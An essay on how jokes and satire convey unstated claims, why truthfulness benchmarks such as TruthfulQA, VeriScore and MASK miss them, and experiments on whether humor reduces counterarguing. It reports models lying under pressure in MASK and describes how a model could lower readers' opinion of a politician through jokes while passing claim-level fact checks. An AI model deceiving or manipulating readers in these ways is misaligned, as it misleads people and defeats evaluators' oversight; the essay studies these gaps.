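# Persuasion by Humor and the Limits of Truthfulness Evaluations for AI

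## How can a joke convey a claim without stating it?

Persuasion by humor is the use of jokes, satire and irony to change what people believe about a person, group or policy, or how favorably they see it. People have long worried about its influence. Plato proposed laws against satirists, and England banned the publication of satire in 1599 (LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues, 2014, *Humor Works in Funny Ways*). AI systems that write text now write jokes too, and researchers test these systems for both truthfulness and persuasion. A truthfulness evaluation checks whether a system's statements are accurate, or match what it represents as true. A persuasion evaluation checks whether the system's output changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions. Jokes are hard to evaluate for truthfulness because a joke can make an audience think less of someone without stating anything a fact-checker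 would mark false. Philosophers of language explained much of how this happens decades before machines could do it.

Take two invented jokes about a fictional politician.

Joke A: "Senator Hale knows every page of the housing bill. The lobbyist who wrote it sent him the audiobook."

Joke B: "Senator Hale has the courage of whoever spoke to him last."

To follow the second sentence of Joke A, a listener has to grant that a lobbyist wrote the bill, though nobody takes the audiobook literally. A reporter could establish the lobbyist's authorship from drafts, emails and the memories of staff. The comedian mentions it only in passing, in the phrase "the lobbyist who wrote it", and never presents it as news.

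A reporter would find much less to check in Joke B. The listener expects the stock phrase "the courage of his convictions" and instead hears a line implying that Hale has no convictions of his own. If Hale's votes showed that he rarely changes his mind, the joke would seem unfair, but no single vote or meeting would show it to be false. The listener mainly comes away with a low opinion of Hale.

### What a speaker answers for

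In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili says that a speaker asserts a proposition *p* when she utters an expression whose content is *p*, thereby presents *p* as true, and thereby commits herself to *p*. This commitment makes her accountable, so others may criticize her if *p* turns out false. It also obliges her to defend *p* or take it back when someone fairly asks "Is that true?" or "How do you know?" Someone who flatly says that Luca kissed Mara can't dismiss such a question, whereas someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" can, because it was only a guess.

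Anyone who asks the comedian whether the part about the audiobook is true has missed the joke, but it is sensible to ask her whether a lobbyist really wrote that bill. She has not asserted that a lobbyist wrote it, because none of her sentences has that as its content, and Marsili includes the first condition to exclude whatever a speaker merely implies or presupposes. She may therefore have something to answer for without having asserted anything.

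A minority of philosophers count some indirect messages as assertions, though Marsili suspects that this disagreement is mostly about the word "assertion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) describes the contrast between asserting and implying as "not altogether sharp". Two broader terms can be used without settling the disagreement. Non-assertoric content is anything that a speaker does not put forward as literally true, such as a joke, satire, irony or fiction. An implied claim is a proposition that the audience infers or takes for granted although nobody states it.

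### Working out what the speaker meant

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the standard account of how listeners infer an unstated message. In his opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The words are true, but the listener has to work out why the speaker mentioned prison. People expect contributions to a conversation to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and Grice set out these expectations as maxims. When a speaker openly breaks a maxim, and seems neither to be withdrawing from the conversation nor trying to mislead, the listener looks for something the speaker must think if the remark is to make sense. In this example, the speaker might think the friend is the sort of man to give in to temptation. Grice called such a message an implicature.

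His definition covers jokes because it applies to a speaker who only "makes as if to say" something, as well as to one who says it. The comedian makes as if to say that Hale owns an audiobook of a housing bill. That is obviously false, and she knows everyone can see that, but she is plainly trying to get something across. So she must have some related proposition in mind, presumably that all Hale knows about the bill is what the lobbyist told him.

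An implicature can be true or false whether or not the words themselves are true. Grice imagined a reviewer who writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of "Home Sweet Home". The description is accurate but cruel, because the reader wonders why the reviewer avoided the word "sang" and concludes that the singing was dreadful. A fact-checker who checked each sentence of the review would find no error.

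Implicatures can also be vaguer than plain statements usually are. Often several explanations would make sense of a remark, and Grice held that when the list of them is open, what the speaker implicates is correspondingly indefinite. Joke B, for example, would make sense if Hale were a coward, or gullible, or merely empty. A checker who wants one proposition to test has to choose among these, and the comedian can always reply that she meant another.

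### Slipping a claim into the background

Joke A conveys its claim about the lobbyist differently. Listeners need to assume that a lobbyist wrote the bill to understand the remark, rather than infer it as the point. Philosophers call a proposition that a speaker takes for granted in this way a presupposition, and the usual test is whether it survives negation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martha drank John's home brew whether or not she regrets drinking it. Likewise, "The lobbyist who wrote it did not send him the audiobook" still presupposes that a lobbyist wrote the bill. A heckler who shouts "No, he didn't!" denies that the lobbyist sent the audiobook but doesn't dispute that he wrote the bill.

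*Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) explains how a speaker can take for granted something her listeners never believed. If a remark is acceptable only given some presupposition, and that presupposition is missing, then within limits the presupposition "springs into existence" and makes the remark acceptable. Lewis called this accommodation and contrasted it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking there does not turn three balls into four. Accommodation happens only if nobody objects. A listener is free to call out "But France has three kings!", though few people do this sort of thing at a comedy show.

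Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, explains how a listener can come to believe something that a speaker only presupposes. Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he recognizes that she is treating this as shared information, and he assumes that she knows whether she has one. So he comes to believe it, and it becomes part of their common ground, the information that both treat as shared.

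This example depends largely on Bob's assumption that Alice knows. Joke A's audience makes no comparable assumption, since people don't suppose that comedians are well informed about who drafts housing bills. Stalnaker mentions a further limit: news that a listener will want to comment on is awkward to present as background. In his example, taken from the linguist Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father, who didn't know she was engaged, that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The claim that a lobbyist wrote the housing bill is news of this kind, so some listeners would probably balk at it.

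Listeners may doubt the claim and still laugh, because common ground does not require belief. To accept a proposition, in Stalnaker's sense, is to treat it as true for some purpose, as people do when they grant a point for the sake of argument. On his final definition, *p* is common ground in a group when all its members accept *p* for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. An audience can therefore accept the joke's premise about the lobbyist only while the joke lasts and leave with no new belief about the bill, or they may go on believing it. We can use the theory to work out what a listener must accept, but we need experiments to find out how much of it she still believes afterward.

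### Irony and the attitude it carries

The first sentence of Joke A is praise when read alone, but the second makes it ironic by showing that the speaker does not mean it. Grice treated irony as a kind of implicature. In his example, a man says "X is a fine friend" just after X has betrayed his secret to a business rival. Everyone present knows that he cannot believe this, so they look for an obviously related proposition and settle on the opposite.

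Popa-Wyatt (2014) objects that accounts of this type leave out the mocking, scorn or teasing that gives speakers a reason to use irony. If the man wanted only to convey that X is a bad friend, he could have said so. Two later theories start from the attitude. Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, treated irony as an echo. The speaker repeats a thought or remark that she attributes to someone else, while tacitly dissociating herself from it. On the rival theory, she pretends to perform a speech act and expects the audience to see through the pretence to the mockery behind it. So the comedian is either echoing what Hale's press office might say about him or pretending to be a loyal aide. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, reports that some theorists could see no real difference between the two accounts. The choice hardly matters for persuasion,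 because on either theory the audience picks up contempt for Hale, an attitude that is neither true nor false.

### "Just kidding"

A speaker who leaves the main point unstated can also deny having meant it. In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Camp describes insinuation as uttering a sentence with an innocuous literal message, L, in order to communicate a risky message, Q. If challenged about Q, the speaker says that she was "just saying" L. This denial often works even when everyone knows she meant Q. Witek sees a tension here, because on Grice's account communication depends on speakers making their intentions open, while an insinuator wants hers understood but kept off the record.

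Jokers have even more room for denial, because they can also disown L. Camp's example is a 1973 exchange between President Nixon and the reporter Helen Thomas. Nixon remarked on her slacks in front of the press, had her turn around, and asked whether slacks cost less than gowns. She said no. "Then change," he said, to roaring laughter. He had conveyed a view about how women should dress that would have been controversial even in 1973 if he had spelled it out. If Thomas had objected, she would have looked like a woman who couldn't take a joke.

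The ordinary ways of objecting fail too. "That's not true" denies only L. A listener can instead ask "Wait, are you saying that Q?", but then the listener has put Q into words, and the speaker can answer "You said it, not me." Hale's press secretary would face this problem with Joke A, because announcing that no lobbyist wrote the housing bill would get people talking about who did.

People also decide after the fact whether they were joking. In 2016, Donald Trump called Barack Obama the founder of ISIS and insisted that he meant it, then said under criticism that he had been sarcastic. In 2019, many viewers took Nancy Pelosi's slow clapping at Trump's State of the Union address as sarcasm, but she said that it was sincere. Some people prepare in advance to claim that they were joking. In *The degenerative aesthetics of the dankest meme lords*, Bricker (2025) argues that the typos, clashing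 fonts and crude cropping of far-right memes serve this purpose, because such a shoddy picture hardly looks like something its maker could mean seriously.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker holds that nobody can ever hold a speaker to an insinuated message. Camp disagrees, and her reason seems right. A denial is plausible only if the words have another reasonable interpretation in their context, and sometimes they have none that would clear the speaker. The teller of Joke B has plenty of other interpretations to offer. The teller of Joke A can deny that she was calling Hale corrupt, but every reading of "the lobbyist who wrote it" implies that a lobbyist wrote it. She would have to say that she made the lobbyist up, and that excuse works better in a comedy club than in a campaign advertisement.

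### Kinds of satire

Jokes A and B are both satire, which is humor that criticizes a person, group, institution or policy. *Developing a Normative Approach to Political Satire* (Holbert, 2013) traces the word to the Latin *satura*, roughly "a mixed bag", which still fits because one piece of satire may combine irony, sarcasm and parody. Parody is comic imitation of a recognizable style or form, such as a mock news broadcast. It doesn't have to criticize anybody, and some satire, including Jokes A and B, contains no parody.

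Satire doesn't belong to one political side either. Bricker argues that it is a manner people can adopt in any medium and for any cause. Many scholars in the 2000s and early 2010s, thinking of *The Daily Show*, considered satire liberal by nature and good for democracy, a view Bricker rejects.

Experimenters often divide satire into Horatian, which is light and playful, and Juvenalian, which is harsh and indignant. The types are named after the Roman poets Horace (65–8 BC) and Juvenal (AD 60–140). Joke A is closer to Horatian satire; a Juvenalian version would drop the audiobook and dwell on the families whom the bill put out of their homes. LaMarre and colleagues place the types at or near the ends of a continuum. They also admit that the distinction comes from literary criticism and that no study has tested all the dimensions on which the types supposedly differ. A "Juvenalian" clip in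 an experiment may therefore differ from a "Horatian" one in difficulty or subject as well as in harshness.

### What changes, and by how much

A belief is something a person holds to be true, while an attitude is a favorable or unfavorable evaluation. A joke can change one without changing the other. After Joke A, a listener may believe that a lobbyist wrote the bill but think no worse of Hale, because she assumes lobbyists write most bills. After Joke B, she may like him less without being able to name anything she has learned about him, and an experiment that measured only beliefs would miss that change.

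Researchers often report such changes as a standardized effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose people who heard Joke B rate Hale at 45 on a 100-point scale, people who heard no joke rate him at 50, and the standard deviation is 25. Then *d* is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, and at that size the two groups' ratings overlap almost entirely. Some studies of satire report a correlation, *r*, instead. Holbert counts an *r* of .10 or less as small and one above .30 as large. For two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about .10.

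### Three cases for a fact-checker

The claim about the audiobook in Joke A is literally false, and the speaker expects nobody to believe it. A checker would be right to mark it false, but that finding matters only if a listener didn't realize it was a joke.

Joke A implies that a lobbyist wrote Hale's bill, a claim that someone can check. If Hale's own staff wrote it, the joke may leave people with a false belief. A truthfulness evaluation could catch this, but only if the evaluator first identifies the claim in the phrase that implies it and tests it separately.

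Joke B expresses a judgment of Hale but makes no claim, stated or implied, that could be checked. It may still lose Hale votes. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to ask people who heard the joke what they think of him and compare their answers with those of people who did not hear it.

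## What do truthfulness evaluations check, and what do they leave out?

In the simplest truthfulness evaluations, an evaluator asks a language model questions with known answers and compares its replies with those answers. Other evaluations split a long text into separate claims and check each one, or compare what a model says under pressure with what it says in neutral conditions. All of these designs need a proposition that is either true or false, and Joke B does not supply one.

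### Questions with reference answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of the model GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Lin and colleagues judged claims by whether they were literally true of the real world, so they would mark "Libras have friendly personalities" as false. But an answer counted as truthful if it merely avoided asserting a falsehood, so "No comment" passed. Since a model could get a perfect score by saying this every time, they scored informativeness separately. A model that answered a question about Hale with Joke B might also pass, because someone who is joking asserts nothing, or it might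 fail because the grader took the words literally.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TruthfulQA as saturated, meaning that newer models score too high on it to be told apart. OpenAI released a harder test, SimpleQA, in 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it has 4,326 short questions, each with a single verifiable answer. Haas and colleagues removed duplicates and faulty answers and kept 1,000 difficult questions, such as the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim.

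A second model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The final score combines the percentage of all questions answered correctly with the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. It uses the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower number. Claude Opus 4, for example, got 54% of its attempted questions right but skipped so many that it got only 19% of all questions right. Its score was 28. The best model in that 2025 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6. Models with search tools did almost perfectly, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model has memorized.

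Haas and colleagues also tell the grading model to ignore anything in a reply beyond the direct answer, unless it contradicts the reference. Suppose someone asks who sponsored the housing bill, and a model replies, "Senator Hale, who has the courage of whoever spoke to him last." If Hale did sponsor it, the grader should mark the reply correct. An evaluator also couldn't easily turn the insult into a separate question. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later benchmark with a similar question set, requires each answer to be a short item such as a name or a number, to stay the same over time, and to have support in Wikipedia.

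### Splitting a text into claims

To check longer texts, researchers use a model to break the text into short claims, a search step to collect evidence on each claim, and a model to decide whether the evidence supports it. The score in *FActScore* (2023) is the share of claims that are supported, so a biography with 15 supported claims out of 20 gets 75%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) spells out that the method assumes nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that it gives every claim equal weight. Researchers still use the method. *It's All Training* (2026) applies it to what new models write about the subjects of Wikipedia articles, and some large studies of AI persuasion run similar checks on what their models tell people.

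These pipelines work well on texts full of facts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors compared 410 extracted claims with the original texts and found only one that misstated its source.

Figurative language causes more trouble because a pipeline can extract it as a factual claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example from SAFE, a pipeline that checks claims against web searches. SAFE extracted "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" as a claim to verify from a passage about betacyanin, a plant pigment. The paper's own pipeline, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, using a prompt that tells the extracting model to leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions and advice, and to write "No verifiable claim" when nothing remains. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims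 to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

Song and colleagues also measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, in different kinds of text. GPT-4 produced about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in stories.

VeriScore rewards a text for containing enough facts as well as for getting them right. Precision, *P*, is the share of claims that have support. Recall, *R*, is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, with a maximum of 1. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in models' responses to that kind of prompt. The score is the harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a text has 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and *K* is 30, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.6. A text with no supported claims scores 0. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure,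 with GPT-5 running the pipeline. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes both SAFE and VeriScore in its comparisons, so researchers are still using two pipelines that would treat a joke quite differently.

### Jokes A and B in the pipeline

Suppose a model writes a profile of Senator Hale that includes both jokes. An extractor that takes everything literally would find four claims in them: Hale knows every page of the housing bill, a lobbyist wrote the bill, the lobbyist sent Hale the audiobook, and Hale has the courage of whoever spoke to him last. If a lobbyist did write the bill, a search might support that claim, and the jokes would score 25%. Otherwise they would score 0%. Either way, the model loses three-quarters of the score because of figures of speech that fooled nobody. The claim that a lobbyist wrote the bill is the only one that could give readers a false belief, but it counts the same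 as each of the others.

An extractor with VeriScore's instructions might treat all three sentences as jokes or opinions and extract no claims. The effect on the score then depends on the scoring rule. If the jokes were the whole response, VeriScore would give it 0, the same as a page of falsehoods. *It's All Training* instead drops a subject from its comparison of two models if either model's text has no claim that the source supports or contradicts. If the jokes appear in a longer profile with 20 claims, all supported, the share of supported claims is 100% with or without the jokes.

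A better extractor would extract the claim that a lobbyist wrote the bill and ignore the audiobook. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a pipeline called Claimify that might do this. It rewrites each sentence to keep only the verifiable part, drops sentences whose ambiguity the context can't resolve, and puts inferred context in brackets. Metropolitansky and Larson also require the text to entail each extracted claim, meaning that if the text is true, the claim must be true too. The claim about the lobbyist meets this requirement because the joke presupposes it.

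The joke implies that Hale knows only what the lobbyist told him, but the sentence does not entail this, because he could have received an audiobook from the lobbyist and still have read the bill himself. An extractor that follows the rule will therefore leave this implicature out. The rule is sensible, because without it a checker could attribute claims to the writer that the writer did not make. But it also means that the pipeline never tests this joke's main message, and that even a perfect extractor would return nothing from Joke B.

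Serious prose can also pass these checks while misleading readers. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines facts about two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the paragraph scores 100% on FActScore, even though a reader would think the two men were one person. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) assumes that a text's implied meaning includes the inferences readers would typically draw. On that view, a fact-checker should check what both the Hanley paragraph and Joke A imply.

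### Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because something pushes it to lie. To separate the two, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to lie about the proposition. Several neutral prompts ask about it too, and if the answers to these are consistent, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and to write disinformation.

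A judge model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares that answer with the tested model's belief. A mismatch counts as a lie. The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model does not lie, including those where it gives an evasive reply. In early 2025, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Developers have since replaced both models.

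Ren and colleagues deliberately kept humor out by excluding silly and obviously fictional requests, such as one to say that the Moon is made of cheese, because these may not produce real deceit. They also excluded matters of opinion, which rules out Joke B, and lies of omission. Joke A could in principle be tested, using a proposition about who wrote the bill. But the judge model counts noncommittal phrases like "some people say" as no clear answer, and it might well count a joke the same way. A model could then tell Joke A without lowering its honesty score, even if it had learned that Hale's staff wrote the bill.

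### Can an automated judge recognize satire?

A judge model would have to identify a joke as a joke before it could handle it properly. This is difficult with satire that imitates news, which also fools some human readers. *WISE* (2025) notes that classifiers trained to separate satire from real news often pick up fake news too, because satire and fake news share language patterns.

Current models' accuracy depends on the material. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) used sentences that mix languages. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, classified 62% of them correctly without training on the task and 74% with it. The strongest models would probably do better on plain English. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) has models explain the satire in 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from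 The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. A judge model scores whether each explanation names the real target of the satire and whether it explains how the satire works. Both skills would help with Joke A, but every article in the set is satire, so the test can't measure how often a model mistakes news for a joke.

*Deceptive Humor* (2025) comes closer to Joke A because its jokes are built around fabricated claims. Even after extra training, language models did worse than much smaller, older text classifiers at rating how satirical each joke was and classifying its type of humor. Those tests date from early 2025, so newer models may have caught up.

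An AI judge that rarely confuses true and false may still call true stories fake more often in some genres than in others. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four leading models true stories and counted how often they called them fake. GPT-5.2 made this mistake 8.8 percentage points more often with entertainment news than with hard news, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made it 10.1 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Entertainment news differs from satire, but an evaluator who uses GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge should at least check how it treats comedy.

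One truthfulness test, in *Phare* (2025), uses satire. Evaluators take a question that has a satirical answer, ask a model the question seriously, and check whether it repeats the satirical answer as fact. This measures whether satire misleads the model, but not how the model's own satire affects readers.

### Can it find the implied claim?

A judge would also have to work out what a joke implies, and researchers can ask a model to do this. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) prompts a model for the single most likely presupposition or implicature behind a post about a social group. One answer might be enough for the phrase about the lobbyist, but Joke B has several reasonable interpretations. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) prompts a model for every assumption in a statement and tells it that there is always at least one. Given Joke B, a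 model could satisfy this prompt by reporting that somebody has spoken to Hale, which is true but irrelevant.

Models often miss false assumptions when nobody points them out. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) put the same false claims into five kinds of question. Models did worst on questions that presupposed the claim, passing on the misinformation in about 60% of their responses. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found a similar weakness with false presuppositions about politicians. Joke A would contain one if Hale's own staff had written the bill. Adding a separate check for false presuppositions may not help, because *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* reports that weak checks make models worse at answering questions. Jokes also require separating the presupposition from the nonsense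 around it.

### Why the tests stop at statements

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give good reasons for not expecting truthfulness tests to catch everything. They distinguish broad truthfulness, which includes not using true statements to mislead, from narrow truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods. They would like AI systems to have both, but they propose standards only for the narrow kind because the broad kind is too vague for developers to follow or outsiders to judge fairly. Their standard ignores why a system made a statement and how any particular listener reacts to it. An evaluator who judged statements by the damage they did would have to trace their later effects, and would miss people who never realized they had been deceived.

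This narrow standard can still cover some implied claims. Evans and colleagues say that an evaluator must first interpret a statement, and should weigh each reading of an ambiguous one by how likely listeners are to adopt it. An evaluator could therefore count the implied claim about the lobbyist. Evans and colleagues also suggest that users question a system about what it has said. If asked "Did a lobbyist really write that bill?", a truthful system should give a straight answer. These measures do little about Joke B, because a straight answer to "Is Hale really so easily led?" would be another opinion. Fiction meets their standard if the system first says that it is fiction, and a joke introduced as a joke presumably would too.

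Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could take control of the institutions that judge truth and use them for censorship or propaganda. That danger would grow if evaluators began marking ridicule as false. Someone who thinks Hale is brave may dispute Joke B, but an evaluator should not record it as a factual error.

So a truthfulness evaluation works correctly when it doesn't flag Joke B, but a high score isn't evidence that a model has little influence on its readers. A model could write a profile of Hale with a hundred accurate sentences about his voting record and a joke like B after every tenth one. A claim-splitting pipeline could correctly rate every checkable claim in the profile as true, no matter how much the jokes had lowered readers' opinion of him.

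## Does humor make people argue back less?

When a political opponent says that a lobbyist wrote Hale's housing bill, a listener may silently question the source or object that Hale's own staff wrote it. Psychologists call this counterarguing, whether it happens during the message or soon after. If people counterargue less when they are laughing, a comedian could get an audience to accept a claim that it would reject in a speech. According to *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, experiments consistently find that people raise fewer objections to the premise of a humorous message. But researchers disagree about why, and they have yet to find strong and consistent evidence that humor persuades. The reason matters because some of the things that might reduce counterarguing would also keep the joke from influencing anyone.

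### When people scrutinize a message

Most of this research starts from the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo set out in 1986. Elaboration means thinking through a message's arguments, and people do much of it only when they are both motivated and able. A tenant whose rent depends on a housing bill has a motive to think about a speech on it, but she may not be able to if she hears the speech while driving through heavy traffic. When people have both the motive and the ability, they follow what Petty and Cacioppo called the central route to persuasion, where good arguments persuade them and bad ones put them off. On the peripheral route, people rely instead on cues such as the speaker's charm or the length of the applause. Most listeners fall somewhere between the two, because scrutiny is a matter of degree.

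Less scrutiny can hurt a speaker whose arguments are strong. In the 1970s, psychologists distracted people while they listened to arguments. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, because listeners missed the flaws in the weak arguments and the merits of the strong ones. A joke that stops people from thinking should therefore help a comedian with a flimsy case against Hale, but may make a solid case less persuasive. The model also implies that attitudes formed with little thought fade sooner.

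Some evidence from advertising fits the idea that humor acts as a peripheral cue. *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* cites research in which humorous advertisements worked better on people who tend not to scrutinize messages than on people who do.

### Three explanations

Young (2008) proposed that getting a joke uses up the mental capacity a listener needs to object to it. Her account draws on incongruity theory, which holds that a joke leads the listener to expect one thing and then delivers another, so the listener has to reinterpret what came before. With Joke B, the listener must spot the altered stock phrase and work out the insult before asking whether it is fair to Hale, and by then the comedian may have started the next joke.

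Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) attribute the lack of counterarguments to motivation, with the audience able to object but seeing no point in rebutting a joke. This is message discounting, which means dismissing a message as "only a joke" that need not affect one's judgment.

In *At Odds*, Boukes, Boomgaarden and colleagues tested a third possibility, that satire absorbs people so much that they don't think of objections. Someone engrossed in a film rarely looks for faults in the plot, even if the plot is easy to follow and they care how it ends.

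The *Handbook* points out that it matters a great deal which of the first two explanations is right. If people stop objecting because they have decided to treat something as a joke, the joke's power to persuade them depends on their willingness to play along. If they stop because the joke has used up their attention, they can't control whether it persuades them.

All three accounts predict fewer objections, but they differ about what happens to attitudes:

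| Account | When objections should fall most | Attitudes right after the joke | Attitudes weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | When the joke is hard to work out | Closer to the joke's message, if its case is weak | The change fades |
| Discounting | When the joke is plainly not serious | Little or no change | The change may grow as people forget why they dismissed the message |
| Absorption | When the audience is most engrossed | Closer to the joke's message | No clear prediction |

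An experiment that only counts objections therefore can't show which account is right. It also can't show that a joke persuaded anyone, because people who discount a message as just a joke may both scrutinize it less and be less influenced by it.

### How researchers count objections

In thought listing, participants watch or read a message and then write down whatever went through their minds. Coders mark each thought as an objection, an agreement or neither. Someone who has just heard Joke A might write "Ha," "Who says a lobbyist wrote it?" and "They all do that." A coder would count one objection among three thoughts.

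The method records only what people remember and are willing to write. Since objecting to a joke can make a person look humorless, participants may leave out their doubts. Humor would then seem to reduce counterarguing when it had only made people embarrassed to admit to it. Coders also have to decide which comments count as counterarguments. Someone who writes "That's a cheap shot" is objecting to the comedian's manners, and may still believe everything the comedian said about the lobbyist.

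Some researchers instead ask participants to come up with objections. Since everyone then has a reason to try, a difference between groups is more likely to reflect ability than motivation. The task is therefore useful for testing the capacity account, but researchers can learn little from it about how often people watching television at home object unprompted.

Self-report is quicker. Participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "I was looking for flaws in the political arguments made in the video." The answers are easy to average, but people have to notice and recall their own thinking, and someone can look for flaws without finding any.

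Neither thought listing nor self-report works well with irony, because a viewer who objects to an ironist's literal words is often doing what the ironist wants. If a comedian plays a pompous aide who insists that Hale wrote every word of the bill, a viewer who thinks "No, he didn't" has both raised an objection and accepted the satire.

### Is it capacity or discounting?

Young compared how people reacted to late-night political jokes and to serious messages, and found that they scrutinized the jokes less. Her result fits the capacity account, because a joke is harder to work out than a plain statement, but it also fits discounting, because a joke is easier to dismiss.

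A later experiment with 188 people came closer to separating the two explanations. Everyone watched clips of Jon Stewart satirizing American policy toward Iraq on *The Daily Show*. One group's clips relied on sarcasm, which the researchers considered simple, and the other's relied on irony, which they considered complex. All the clips were comedy, so both groups had about the same excuse to dismiss them. The researchers then asked everyone to argue against what Stewart had said, and the irony group challenged the premises of his messages less, as the capacity account predicts. However, the clips may have differed in other ways, and the effect depended on viewers' political efficacy, roughly their confidence that they can understand and influence politics. The two groups' attitudes shifted by similar amounts, so the reduced scrutiny did not detectably increase persuasion.

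Nabi and colleagues ran two studies with funny and serious messages about social issues. They measured discounting by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "The author of the message was just joking." People argued less against the funny messages but also discounted them more, and the funny messages had no clear advantage in changing attitudes at first. This is the pattern in the second row of the table. In the second study, they measured attitudes again after a delay and reported signs that the funny message had become more persuasive.

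However, when researchers had people read specially written satire and ordinary opinion pieces, the readers recognized both Horatian and Juvenalian satire as attempts to persuade them, not just entertain them. They rated the Horatian pieces as weaker messages than the opinion pieces and thought the Horatian pieces had influenced them less, though people may misjudge what influences them.

*The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* describes the evidence for both the capacity and discounting accounts as mixed, which seems fair.

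### Light and harsh satire

Both accounts could be right about different kinds of humor. Holbert and colleagues (2011) ran an early experiment comparing Horatian and Juvenalian satire. According to the summary in *The Bitter Laughter*, people less able to follow politics found Horatian satire funnier, while people more able to follow it preferred Juvenalian satire, and these differences also affected how well they could argue back. The same clip could therefore affect a political novice's ability to argue back differently from an expert's.

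LaMarre and colleagues then tested whether light (Horatian) satire leads people to discount a message while harsh (Juvenalian) satire uses up their capacity to scrutinize it. Their first experiment used online cartoons about American health insurance. The Horatian cartoon featured superhero animals called the Insur-animals, including Co-pay Cobra and Denial Crocodile, who told a boy with a broken leg that he couldn't have an X-ray because the leg was already broken when they arrived. In the Juvenalian cartoon, grim stick figures denounced insurers for paying executives bonuses while denying claims. A control group watched a Tom and Jerry cartoon. The analysis included the 94 of 115 students who could see and hear the video.

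On a five-point scale, the Insur-animals group scored 3.97 for discounting and the stick-figure group scored 3.52. For difficulty in thinking about the political points, which was the measure of used-up capacity, the Insur-animals group scored lower, at 3.54 compared with 4.07. LaMarre and colleagues predicted the direction of both differences. However, at least one of the discounting averages is wrong, because the paper gives 2.12 as the average across all participants, but its three group averages, weighted by group size, come to about 3.1.

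Scrutiny scores were highest among the students who watched Tom and Jerry, even though that cartoon contained no political arguments. Their average agreement that they had been looking for flaws in the video's political arguments was 3.62, compared with 3.37 for the Insur-animals and 2.67 for the stick figures. The Tom and Jerry viewers cannot have been reporting objections to a political message, which casts doubt on the same answers from the other groups.

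LaMarre and colleagues also concede that the stick-figure video was so grim that viewers could have taken it for straightforward argument. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which 168 people watched clips of professional comedy. All the clips first aired on June 28, 2012, the day the US Supreme Court upheld the health care law known as Obamacare. One group watched Jon Stewart tease both President Obama and his opponent, Mitt Romney, about the law. Another watched Stephen Colbert, playing a conservative pundit, rage against it. The control group saw a nonpolitical sketch from *The Tonight Show*.

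| Average on a five-point scale | Stewart (Horatian) | Colbert (Juvenalian) | Nonpolitical sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 3.03 | 2.73 | 3.43 |
| Difficulty thinking about the political points | 2.28 | 3.64 | 2.75 |
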